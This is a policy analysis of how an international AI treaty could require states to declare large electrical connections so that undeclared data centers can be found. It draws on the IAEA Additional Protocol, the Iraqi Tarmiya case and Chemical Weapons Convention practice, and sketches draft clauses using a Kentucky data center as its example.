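# Declaring large electrical connections under an international AI treaty

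## Why an AI treaty would ask about electricity

An international treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence could require each state to report to an international agency (the treaty body) every site that may draw more than a set amount of power from the public grid. The treaty body would compare these reports with other evidence to look for undeclared data centers. The closest precedent is the Additional Protocol, the 1997 model agreement that expanded what states declare to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and where its inspectors may go. The treaty drafts found so far use counts of chips and amounts of training computation, not megawatts.

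### Chips, power and the grid

Developers train the largest AI systems on specialized chips that share one computation and exchange data constantly, so builders pack the chips close together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, describes a standard Nvidia cabinet whose 72 processors use over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times the load of a cabinet in an ordinary data center. By 2025 the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips each and used as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which drew on data from over 500 systems. Later projects are bigger. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as Seattle, which averages around one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW).

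The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW at full load. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same 130 MW can now support more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A single site with 100,000 H100s is a large load for a local utility but a tiny one for a big country. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027, and estimated that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of US generation, 2.5% of China's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. On those figures, the site would use roughly 0.02% of US generation or 0.01% of China's. That is too little to notice in national statistics, though the engineers who built the site's power line would almost certainly know about it.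 Electricity declarations under a treaty therefore have to cover individual sites to be useful.

The natural place to ask about electricity is the grid connection, the point where a site draws power from the public network. To get one, a developer sends the utility or grid operator a request with a location, a maximum load and a date. The operator's engineers study whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the load and, if not, what the operator would have to build. If the developer accepts the cost and timetable, the two sides sign an agreement that sets the connection capacity, which is the most power the site may draw and often more than it actually uses. Construction follows, usually including a new substation for a site of this size, and then the operator energizes the connection (switches it on). Details differ between countries, but the process often takes years and produces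 dated documents with a figure in megawatts, much of this paperwork before any chips arrive.

Companies also build power plants next to data centers, so not all of a site's power has to come through its grid connection. The data center in Abilene, for example, was to start on gas turbines at the site and connect to the grid later. A rule that covered only grid connections would miss this power. Requiring declarations of large connections also depends on training staying concentrated at large sites. Epoch AI's best guess was that developers would keep training in single large data centers for about two more years, but it noted that spreading the work over several places makes it easier to use spare power wherever it exists.

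### What the published proposals count

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has written the most detailed treaty texts. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, limits the computation used to train AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. They would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new agency before starting them.

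The draft would also require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the state has declared and that inspectors can visit. States would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find all such clusters and move them. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as twenty American homes, so no electricity rule could find a cluster that small.

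A revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps the limit of 10^24 FLOP and puts the United States and China in charge of the governing council. It lists power consumption monitoring as one way to locate existing chips, along with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspected sites). It does not require states to hand over a list of electrical connections.

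*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including this one. It divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has reported. Five of the eight proposals list power monitoring as a way to find unreported chips, and six list satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this third job the most likely to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. The value of the rest of the system depends on it, because inspectors who cannot find hidden sites can monitor only the chips that owners choose to show them.

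Four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds. One is by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are a plan for an AI "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Every threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate is computational. The power figures below appear in none of the proposals. They are converted from the computational thresholds for comparison, using 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and the MIRI draft's rating of 990 trillion operations per second (FLOP/s) for one chip.

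| Proposal | Training ban above | Hardware thresholds | Approximate power of that hardware | Lists power monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | – | no |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s | 0.02 MW | yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | license above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | 0.13 MW and 13 MW | yes |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | license above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | 1.3 MW and 130 MW | no |

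Aguirre's ban would apply to sites starting at about the size of the 100,000-chip example above, while the monitoring rule proposed by Scher and colleagues would start at two servers. A declaration rule could help enforce the higher limits, but a treaty would have to rely on chip tracking and informants for small clusters.

The main new proposal of 2026 is "Plan A", published in July by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast, that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into licensed data centers that each side's auditors may enter.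 According to Alexander, large data centers are hard to hide because they use whole power plants' worth of electricity, and the governments could trace the remaining chips through customer records.

No proposal found so far, from 2026 or earlier, names a power threshold. Alexander's summary of Plan A contains none, though one of the plan's more than a dozen technical supplements may cover power in more detail. The absence is understandable, because the drafters want to limit computation and electricity is only a proxy for it. A megawatt can power a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine as well as an AI cluster. A threshold in megawatts would therefore be of little use as a prohibition, and makes more sense as a trigger for questions about a site.

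How much such a trigger would add depends on how many chips the other methods miss. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast write-up on the plan, give a similar figure of about 99% of AI computing power in large data centers that states could declare. Both figures estimate what two cooperating governments might achieve. Researchers using public sources have got much less far. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips have a known owner, but the facilities Epoch AI had identified, in a search confined to large sites, house only 15% of the total. Even if governments traced 98.5% of the 20.2 million, about 300,000 chips would be missing, and at the H100's rate they would draw close to 400 MW. If they were all in one place, they would need a very large grid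 connection or their own power station.

### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty of this kind is under negotiation among all the states that matter most. The United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated gathering of all UN members on the subject. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that on 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing of advanced models before release, common standards with shared reports of serious incidents, and consideration of a new international body to set standards and verify compliance.

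The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, though the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The three requests that Stanciuc describes concern models and the companies that make them, and do not mention chips or electricity. If states ever created a body with the power to verify compliance, it would still be an obvious one to receive declarations.

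By mid-September, AI had risen to the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Commentators disagree about what would bring China into a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any arrangement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still treated verification between the two countries as a possibility to explore in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, and wrote that it could allow more cooperation.

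### The dispute over AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose an AI treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China, and that any slowdown would favor China because it is behind in both chips and models. They cite German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, since one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, the inputs that matter are computing time, model weights, engineering talent and electrical generation, and none of these can be inspected or capped. They want the United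 States to rely on export controls instead.

The claim about electricity is the weakest part of the article's argument. Anyone can copy model weights onto a disk, but power plants, substations and cooling equipment are big and stay where they are. The article itself lists electrical generation among the industrial chokepoints that a state can use against a rival. According to a note in the article, the language model Claude 4.7 largely wrote that section, with human editing. The evidence on smuggling is stronger. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over an alleged scheme to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such cases are a reason to doubt any treaty that relies on chip records alone, and to favor a second, independent record.

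Supporters of verification reply that distrust is the reason to inspect. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a LessWrong post, describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for simple methods available now, such as inspectors who work inside data centers and question the staff. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) starts from pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative technology. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced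 AI requires it.

These replies are persuasive for places that inspectors already know about. The Russian factory had a known address and a gate, but inspectors would not know where to find a hidden data center. Some of the technical work on verification leaves this problem aside. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking what chips are doing, treats data centers unknown to the verifier as out of scope and says the solutions look more political than technological. Dodge and Hochberg's point about unequal enforcement applies here, because a government that wanted to hide a site could also leave its power line off the list.

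A declaration rule would be meant to narrow the gap, and its value depends on three questions. The first is how large a connection must be before a state has to declare it. A high threshold would leave some computing clusters undeclared, while a low one would make the treaty body review many factories and hospitals. The second is which independent records, from utilities or from trade in electrical equipment, could reveal a false or missing declaration. The third is how a treaty can bind a state whose government controls the grid and all the data about it.

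## How the IAEA Additional Protocol works, and how far the comparison holds

The Additional Protocol exists because the IAEA missed a nuclear weapons program in Iraq, which it inspected twice a year. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and IAEA staff checked its reactors and nuclear fuel at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the buildings Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site. Journalists had speculated for years about the rest, but the agency had no hard information.

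After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to reveal its weapons programs and sent inspectors to check. They uncovered a secret effort to enrich uranium. Two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, reported in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that it employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Much of the work took place at sites Iraq had never declared. The IAEA already had the authority to demand special inspections but had never used it, and Davis and Kay found no record that any NPT member had asked for one in Iraq.

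### The power supply at Tarmiya

Iraq's main enrichment plant stood at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. It separated uranium isotopes with large electromagnets, which use a lot of power. Davis and Kay thought the method suited Iraq partly because the country had cheap hydroelectric capacity that often lay idle. An underground line connected the site's 175 MW substation to a larger one several kilometers away, and two buildings beside the main hall held 132 one-megawatt transformers. A leading AI data center needed about 175 MW in 2025, enough to run about 135,000 H100s.

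Iraqi officials told the first inspectors that the site made transformers. Thorne wrote that its huge electrical load and rows of identical distribution cabinets were inconsistent with this. The IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) put the supply to the main hall at more than 100 MW and rejected Iraq's explanation outright. A transformer factory needs machines to shape metal and wind coils, and the hall had none.

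The inspectors applied the same reasoning to smaller sites. One building at Tuwaitha had a 7.4 MW electrical supply, far too much for its size and stated purpose. Officials said that a workshop called Al Hamath was used for truck maintenance, and later said it was used for machining. The inspectors believed neither account, because the workshop had a supply of more than 1 MW and a large cooling system. But they thought the supply was too small for enrichment, and concluded that Iraq had tested magnets there.

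Electricity therefore helped the inspectors identify a building's purpose once they were inside, but it did not lead anyone to Tarmiya. During the war, analysts had picked out the site as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. Inspectors learned its true purpose from several sources, including a defector who had worked on the project, reconnaissance photographs of magnets being moved, and Manhattan Project veterans who studied pictures of the buildings.

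If Iraq had been required to declare large grid connections, it would have had to explain the 175 MW at Tarmiya or leave the site off its list. A false explanation would probably have failed at the first visit, as the transformer story did. Leaving the site off would have been safer for Iraq, although the Yugoslav firm that built the plant and its utilities could have exposed the omission. The records of the national power company, the Iraqi State Electric Establishment, would have been a poor check because the company itself ordered the rough iron cores for the magnets from Europe. A threshold anywhere between 10 and 100 MW would have covered Tarmiya but missed the two smaller sites where Iraq did the development work.

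### What states declare under Article 2

Before 1997, a state without nuclear weapons gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and of the facilities that held it. Its agreement with the agency covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) explains that, in practice, inspectors could examine only what the government had declared. The Protocol addresses this mainly through Article 2, which adds a long list of things to report, many of which involve no nuclear material.

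The protocol's rule on nuclear sites most directly addresses the failure at Tuwaitha. If a site holds declared nuclear material, the state must describe every building on it and what each one is for. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to account for the other three quarters of its research center.

States must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even when the researchers use no nuclear material. The cycle runs from uranium conversion through enrichment and reactors to the reprocessing of spent fuel. States must report any such research that the government funds or controls, but for private research they need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about it and report it.

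Two annexes define the equipment the protocol covers. Annex I lists 15 activities, mostly the manufacture of specialized items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods and electromagnetic isotope separators of the kind Iraq built. The state reports where each activity takes place and on what scale. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose exports the state must report every quarter. Both annexes rely on technical specifications that leave little to interpretation. Graphite, for example, is "nuclear grade" if its impurities amount to less than five parts per million of boron equivalent and its density exceeds 1.5 grams per cubic centimeter, which excludes the graphite used in pencils.

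The Protocol requires states to report the location, status and capacity of their uranium mines and mills. It also requires them to report stocks of uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough for fuel, at every location with more than ten tonnes of uranium or twenty tonnes of thorium. Smaller stocks of more than one tonne must be reported too if their national total exceeds the same limit, which stops a government from avoiding the requirement by dividing its material among many warehouses. A rule on electrical connections would need a similar provision, because a developer could split one large load into several small ones.

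Finally, the state submits its general plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years. These include only plans the government has approved, so they show official policy rather than every company proposal.

A state has 180 days after its protocol enters into force to submit most of this information, and updates it by 15 May each year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives every entry a reference number so that officials can trace changes between years. A state with nothing to report under a heading is asked to enter "Nothing to Declare". This practice is worth copying because, if evidence of a facility later appears, the government cannot claim that it merely left a form blank.

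### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a whole state

The IAEA checks each state's declarations for internal consistency and then against other information, such as environmental samples and records of equipment purchases. To collect the samples, inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories test for tiny traces of nuclear material. If the agency finds an inconsistency, it asks the state to clarify or expand its declaration, and it can seek access to the place in question.

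The agency then assesses the state as a whole. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. For a state that has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA concludes only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it lacks the extra information and access it needs to draw a conclusion about undeclared material.

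Even the broader conclusion means only that the IAEA searched seriously and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Its reliability depends on how thorough the search was, and a state can lose the conclusion if new evidence appears. A treaty body for AI could likewise report each year whether it had found signs of undeclared sites, based on the state's list of large connections, chip records, satellite images and any other information it had.

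### Rare equipment and ordinary power lines

The comparison with the Protocol is weaker on what a declaration reveals. Few organizations make centrifuge rotor tubes, and almost all of them do so for enrichment, so when a state declares such a workshop, the IAEA knows why it matters. A large grid connection reveals much less about its user. If entries gave only a location and a number of megawatts, the treaty body would have a long list of mostly innocent sites and no way to choose among them.

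The inspectors at Tarmiya in Iraq objected to the 100 MW because the site was supposed to be a transformer factory. This suggests that an electricity declaration modeled on the Protocol would need to state what each site does, so that inspectors could ask whether the load fits the activity. No published treaty draft found so far contains such a clause.

Another difference is physical evidence. Enriching uranium can leave particles that inspectors may find long after the machines have gone, but computing leaves no comparable residue. A data center gives off heat, and its cooling equipment may be visible from above, but these signs disappear when the operators switch off and remove the hardware. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to rely more on documents and on reaching a site while it is still running.

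The Iraqi program also shows how a more efficient technology can make electricity use a weaker clue. Iraq pursued centrifuges as well as electromagnets, and Davis and Kay warned that a country could fairly easily conceal a thousand or more centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, because they are so small. As chips become more efficient, more computing capacity would likewise fit under a threshold set in megawatts each year, unless the parties lowered it.

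### A closer parallel in the chemical industry

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faced a problem more like the one electricity poses. There are thousands of factories that make pesticides, dyes or medicines, and they can have much of the equipment needed to make poison gas. Under the Convention, states must declare these factories if they produce more than a set amount, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, and inspectors then visit a sample.

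The rule applies to "other chemical production facilities", which are plants that make organic compounds not on the Convention's lists of weapons-related chemicals. A state must declare a plant site that synthesized more than 200 tonnes of such compounds in the previous calendar year. A lower threshold of 30 tonnes applies to any single compound that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, so most oil refineries do not have to be declared.

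The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, reported 5,502 declarable chemical facilities at the end of 2024, of which 4,617 were these plants (OPCW, 2025). The plants were in 80 countries, and 4,441 were large enough to be open to inspection. So governments have already agreed to list thousands of mostly harmless industrial sites for an international agency, based on size and a rough description of what the sites do.

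Governments gather the information from companies under national law. In Britain, the office responsible contacts about 350 organizations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Declarations under an electricity rule could be easier to check, because both the customer and the grid operator know the size of a connection, whereas a chemical company is often the only party that knows how much it produced. If the customer and the operator are independent, the national authority can ask both and compare their answers.

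The OPCW can visit only a small share of the plants that states declare. In 2024 it inspected 137 of the ordinary plants, or 3% of those open to inspection. At that rate, an average plant would wait about 32 years for a visit, so the agency ranks plants by how relevant they are to the Convention. Among plants in a given state that inspectors have not yet seen, about 70% of inspections go to the most relevant third, according to the OPCW (2022). A treaty body with a long list of electrical connections could likewise give priority to sites with a flat load, heavy cooling or an unclear owner.

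Honest declarations also contain many mistakes. The 200 industrial inspections of 2024 recorded no "uncertainties", the agency's term for doubts about compliance that an inspection could not settle. But in 108 of them the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration, and on three more trips they found that the plant should not have been on the inspection list. Only 76 of the 102 states that reported on their past activities met the deadline. Trade figures were worse, since 567 of 807 chemical transfers above the reporting threshold did not match between the two countries involved. If data on electrical connections had as many errors, most discrepancies would be clerical, and a treaty body that treated each one as a sign of cheating would soon overwhelm its staff and lose credibility.

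Syria is the important counterexample. It joined the Convention in 2013, declared its chemical weapons and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, records that by January 2016 the agency had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared, but could never confirm that the declaration was complete. A special team questioned the government about the gaps for a decade. Under this pressure, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research facilities and six chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the team's 26 issues were still unresolved.

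After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors gained the access they had lacked. By April 2026, the OPCW (2026) had reported that over 100 locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons program. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025.

Syria had a treaty obligation to declare, and a permanent agency with trained inspectors checked its answers. The agency's comparisons found contradictions that forced the government to admit to things it had hidden, but they could not produce a complete list while the government was determined to withhold one. An electricity rule would probably work much the same way against a determined state, with the treaty body learning that the declaration was wrong long before it found the missing site.

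### Who accepts the Protocol, and what it leaves out

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By October 2024, 143 states had one in force, according to *Additional Protocol* (2024), a guide from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Eight states with significant nuclear activities had not begun to negotiate one, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and North Korea. Iran signed in 2003 but never brought its protocol into force. Some governments regard the Protocol as an unnecessary burden on top of their existing safeguards, and Egypt has refused to take on more duties until Israel joins the NPT or the region becomes a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

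The five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers have all accepted versions of the Additional Protocol with easier terms. The American version excludes activities with direct national security significance. The British and French versions cover only activities linked to a state without nuclear weapons. Russia and China report certain trade and cooperation with such states, but their protocols do not give IAEA inspectors access to any facility. India, which has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, reports only its nuclear-related exports.

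These exceptions make some sense in the nuclear case, because everyone already knows that states such as Russia have nuclear weapons. The IAEA uses information from the nuclear powers mainly to detect secret programs elsewhere. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the two most important states to check, so a version of the Protocol that exempted them would fail at its main purpose. The nuclear precedent shows that many smaller states will declare a great deal, but it gives much less reason to think that the great powers would. The Chemical Weapons Convention is again the better model, because its duties are the same for all 193 members.

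The Protocol also gives inspectors narrower rights than the IAEA's founding statute, which provides for "access at all times to all places and data and to any person". Goldschmidt (2008), who once headed the agency's inspection department, draws this contrast in *IAEA Safeguards* and attributes the Protocol's many limits to five years of negotiation among member states. Inspectors can request access to a location that the state has not declared, but they must give a reason and notice, and the state can dispute the terms.

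One gap that Goldschmidt identifies is that the IAEA has no routine way to learn what happens to sensitive equipment that a state makes for itself or removes from a closed plant. Declarations of electrical connections could have a similar gap. A smelter that shuts down may leave behind a connection of several hundred megawatts. If the state had declared the connection once as a smelter's and never had to report a change of use, a data center could take over the supply while the declaration still listed a smelter.

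### Proving that something is absent

A government has to decide how much doubt to tolerate about sites it cannot find. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar decision in early 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides also needed inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks.

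Daley applies the lesson to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare large AI training runs in advance. Daley considers monitoring computing resources the most straightforward option, because data centers and their power sources are visible structures whose operators could be required to hand over records "once identified". But any measure that reassures one side may also reveal the other's secrets. Limits on access protect those secrets but leave doubt, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand more inspection. Better AI tools for analyzing the data would help detect violations, but would also help each side infer things the other never agreed to disclose.

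A list of large electrical connections would have this problem from the start. More detail about each site's location, load and purpose would make a hidden data center easier to spot, but it would also reveal more to rivals about military bases and arms factories. States would be tempted to withhold entries on security grounds, leaving the kind of gaps the list is meant to remove.

Daley's argument assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing. If one of them expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it would have little reason to give any warning, and better verification would not change that. If both do want warning, the example of 1963 suggests that they should agree early on how much undeclared computing capacity they can accept. The declaration threshold would express that amount in megawatts. Engineers can say how many chips a given threshold would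 leave undeclared, but they cannot say how many would be too many.

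## What would be declared, and when

A state required to declare large electrical connections would need to know how to measure one and when in a project to report it. No published treaty draft found so far specifies either. The five-paragraph clause here is therefore an illustration, adapted from ideas in the Additional Protocol, the MIRI draft and ordinary utility contracts.

The example in this section is a data center that TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company moving into AI, is building on the site of a closed aluminum smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky. According to TeraWulf's *Energy Plan Submitted to the Kentucky Energy and Environment Cabinet* (2026), the company signed an agreement with two local utilities, Big Rivers and Kenergy, on 20 March 2026 for a supply of 482 MW. Computing equipment will use about 370 MW, and the rest will go to cooling, electrical losses and other needs. In July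 TeraWulf announced that it would lease the site to the AI developer Anthropic for 20 years.

### Four ways to measure a connection

The 482 MW is the site's connection capacity. Three other figures describe its size. The transformer rating is the most power the site's transformers can carry without overheating. Peak demand is the highest draw the meter records over a short interval, often 15 or 30 minutes. Annual energy is the electricity the site uses in a year, in megawatt-hours (MWh), and dividing it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power.

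Only the first figure in the table comes from the Hawesville contract. The others assume three transformers rated at 300 megavolt-amperes (MVA) each and servers that run a little below the contract limit. For this kind of load, one MVA is close to one megawatt.

| Measure | Figure for the example site | How an operator could make the site look smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | 482 MW | Sign for less, then exceed the limit with the utility's help |
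| Transformer rating | 900 MVA, or 600 MVA with one transformer out of service | Remove or relabel very heavy equipment |
| Peak demand | 430 MW | Slow the chips down, or run generators on site |
| Annual energy | 3.2 million MWh, an average of 365 MW | Open late in the year, or run generators on site |

Annual energy is the easiest of these to understate, and it can mislead even when reported honestly. If the site opened on 1 July with 100 MW of servers, it would use about 440,000 MWh by the end of December. Averaged over the whole year, that is 50 MW, about a tenth of the contracted capacity. Peak demand would be 100 MW, far below what the site could use a year later. Both figures are zero until the site opens, so neither can give early warning.

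The contract figure is set before the building goes up. A commercial customer has good reasons to get it right, because it cannot run all its servers if it asks for too little and pays for unused capacity if it asks for too much. TeraWulf's transmission charge depends on the capacity it reserves and will exceed $10 million a year. Many American states also make large customers pay for at least 60 to 85% of their contracted demand, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025). At 85%, a 482 MW customer would pay for about 410 MW even with every server switched off. These incentives do not work where a government owns both the utility and the data center, because officials can write whatever number they like in the contract.

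Transformer capacity is the hardest figure to understate. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and an inspector can read the rating on a plate fixed to the tank. Their combined rating usually exceeds what the site needs, because engineers install a spare in case one fails. A fairer figure is the firm rating, which leaves out the largest transformer and comes to 600 MVA in the example. A clause could use the contract figure or the firm rating, whichever is higher. This would bring in some sites that are really just below the threshold, but they would only have to make an extra declaration.

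### Counting power from every source

A site with its own generators can use more power than its grid connection supplies. A 2025 law in West Virginia lets data centers with at least 90 MW of computing load generate and use their own power independently of regulated utilities. A site that took 60 MW from the grid and 90 MW from its own gas turbines could run 150 MW of equipment, but a rule that counted only the grid connection would record 60 MW.

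Standby generators complicate the sum. Data centers commonly keep diesel generators for power cuts, and counting these could roughly double the apparent size of an ordinary site. But if the rule ignored them, an operator could describe its main turbines as standby equipment. Texas requires large users to disclose any backup generation that can cover more than half of their load, as Idaho National Laboratory notes. A treaty could likewise ask for every generator to appear in the entry, and leave out of the total only those with permission to run for a small number of hours a year. The first paragraph of the clause might read:

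> 1. Each Party shall declare every site whose total capacity exceeds the declaration threshold, apart from power stations that only supply the grid. Total capacity means the higher of the connection capacity and the firm rating of the site's transformers, plus all on-site generation except generators not permitted to run more than 200 hours a year.

A developer could still stay under the threshold by splitting a load. Two utilities might each supply half of a campus, or a company might build a row of halls and give each one its own contract, with a different subsidiary as the customer. The MIRI draft treaty, published on If Anyone Builds It, covers the same problem with chips. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together, and it bars states from breaking up a cluster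 to bring it below the limit. An equivalent rule for electricity would add up all the connections to one site and treat neighboring sites as one if they have the same owner or user.

Adding up all of one owner's connections in a country would bring in businesses of no interest to an AI inspector, such as a supermarket chain whose 400 stores use half a megawatt each, or 200 MW in total. The Additional Protocol's rule on uranium avoids this problem by ignoring the smallest stocks. A similar floor, at a tenth of the declaration threshold, would work for electricity. With an illustrative threshold of 100 MW, the floor would be 10 MW. The supermarkets would then be excluded, while five 30 MW sites with one owner would total 150 MW and have to be declared.

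> 2. A Party shall add together all connections and generators that serve one site. It shall treat neighboring sites as one if they share an owner, an end user, or a private power or data cable. If one owner or end user has several sites that each exceed a tenth of the threshold and together exceed the threshold, the Party shall declare them all.

### What each entry contains

The adding-up rule works only if the national authority knows who is behind each site, and the name on an electricity contract may not reveal this. At Hawesville the customer is Justified DataPower LLC, a subsidiary of TeraWulf. Kenergy is the retail supplier, and Big Rivers buys the power on the regional market. An AI inspector would most want to know about Anthropic, which will pay about $10 billion for the servers and other computing equipment. But TeraWulf announced Anthropic's lease more than three months after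 signing the electricity contract. A declaration copied from the contract would have left Anthropic out.

An annex to the treaty could list the required information, so that the parties could add to it without renegotiating the main text.

| Field | What the state would enter | How it would help the treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates, a site boundary and the substation that feeds it | Analysts can find the site on satellite images |
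| Owner and end user | The customer, its ultimate owner, and whoever runs the main equipment | Links sites that one company holds through several subsidiaries |
| Capacity and voltage | Connection capacity, firm transformer rating and line voltage | A high-voltage line to a site with a small contract suggests room for a larger load |
| Stated use | The main activity, with the share of capacity for each if there are several | Inspectors can ask whether the load and the building fit the activity |
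| On-site generation | The capacity, fuel and permitted hours of each generator | Shows power that does not pass through the grid connection |
| Ramp schedule | Expected load in each quarter until the site reaches full capacity | Tells inspectors when to expect new equipment |
| Dates | Agreement, start of construction, energization and latest change | Allows comparison with utility records and images |

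The ramp schedule matters because operators fill large data centers in stages. In Ohio, for example, the utility AEP's terms for data centers above 25 MW include 12-year contracts and a ramp of at least four years. A site can therefore operate for years at a fraction of its connection capacity. If its load rose much faster than scheduled, or its owner ordered far more cooling equipment than the declared stage required, the treaty body could ask why.

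> 3. Each entry shall contain the information listed in the annex. The first submission for a site shall give its exact location, even if other details are not yet final.

States will worry about handing over a list of this kind, so the treaty would also need rules on who may see the entries.

### When to report a site

The earliest deadline for declaring a connection could be the developer's request to the utility, which would give the most warning. However, a developer can send requests to several utilities for one project. A 2025 Texas law aims to discourage these "phantom loads" by requiring developers to pay at least $100,000 for a study, prove that they control the site, and say whether they have applied to other Texas utilities. The fee is small compared with the $3.5 to $4 billion that TeraWulf expects to spend on buildings and infrastructure at Hawesville, so it may deter casual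 requests but not a well-funded speculator. If states declared every request, the treaty body would have to follow many projects that never went ahead. National authorities could instead keep the individual requests and send the treaty body only yearly totals.

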